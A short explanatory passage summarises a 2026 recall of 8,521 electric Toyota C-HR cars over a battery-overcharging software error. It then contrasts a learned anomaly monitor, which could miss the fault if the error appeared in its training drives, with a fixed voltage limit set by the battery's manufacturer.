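*Loss of drive power from software programming error* (2026) summarises NHTSA data on Toyota's recall of 8,521 electric C-HR cars. In certain driving conditions, a programming error can overcharge the battery, and the drive may then shut down. Battery voltage and current would probably show the overcharging before the shutdown. A monitor trained on drives without those conditions might flag the overcharging as unfamiliar. But if the training drives included overcharging without a shutdown, the monitor could have learned it as normal, because every car had the same error. A fixed voltage limit from the battery's manufacturer could trigger a warning in either case, because it would not depend on the training drives.
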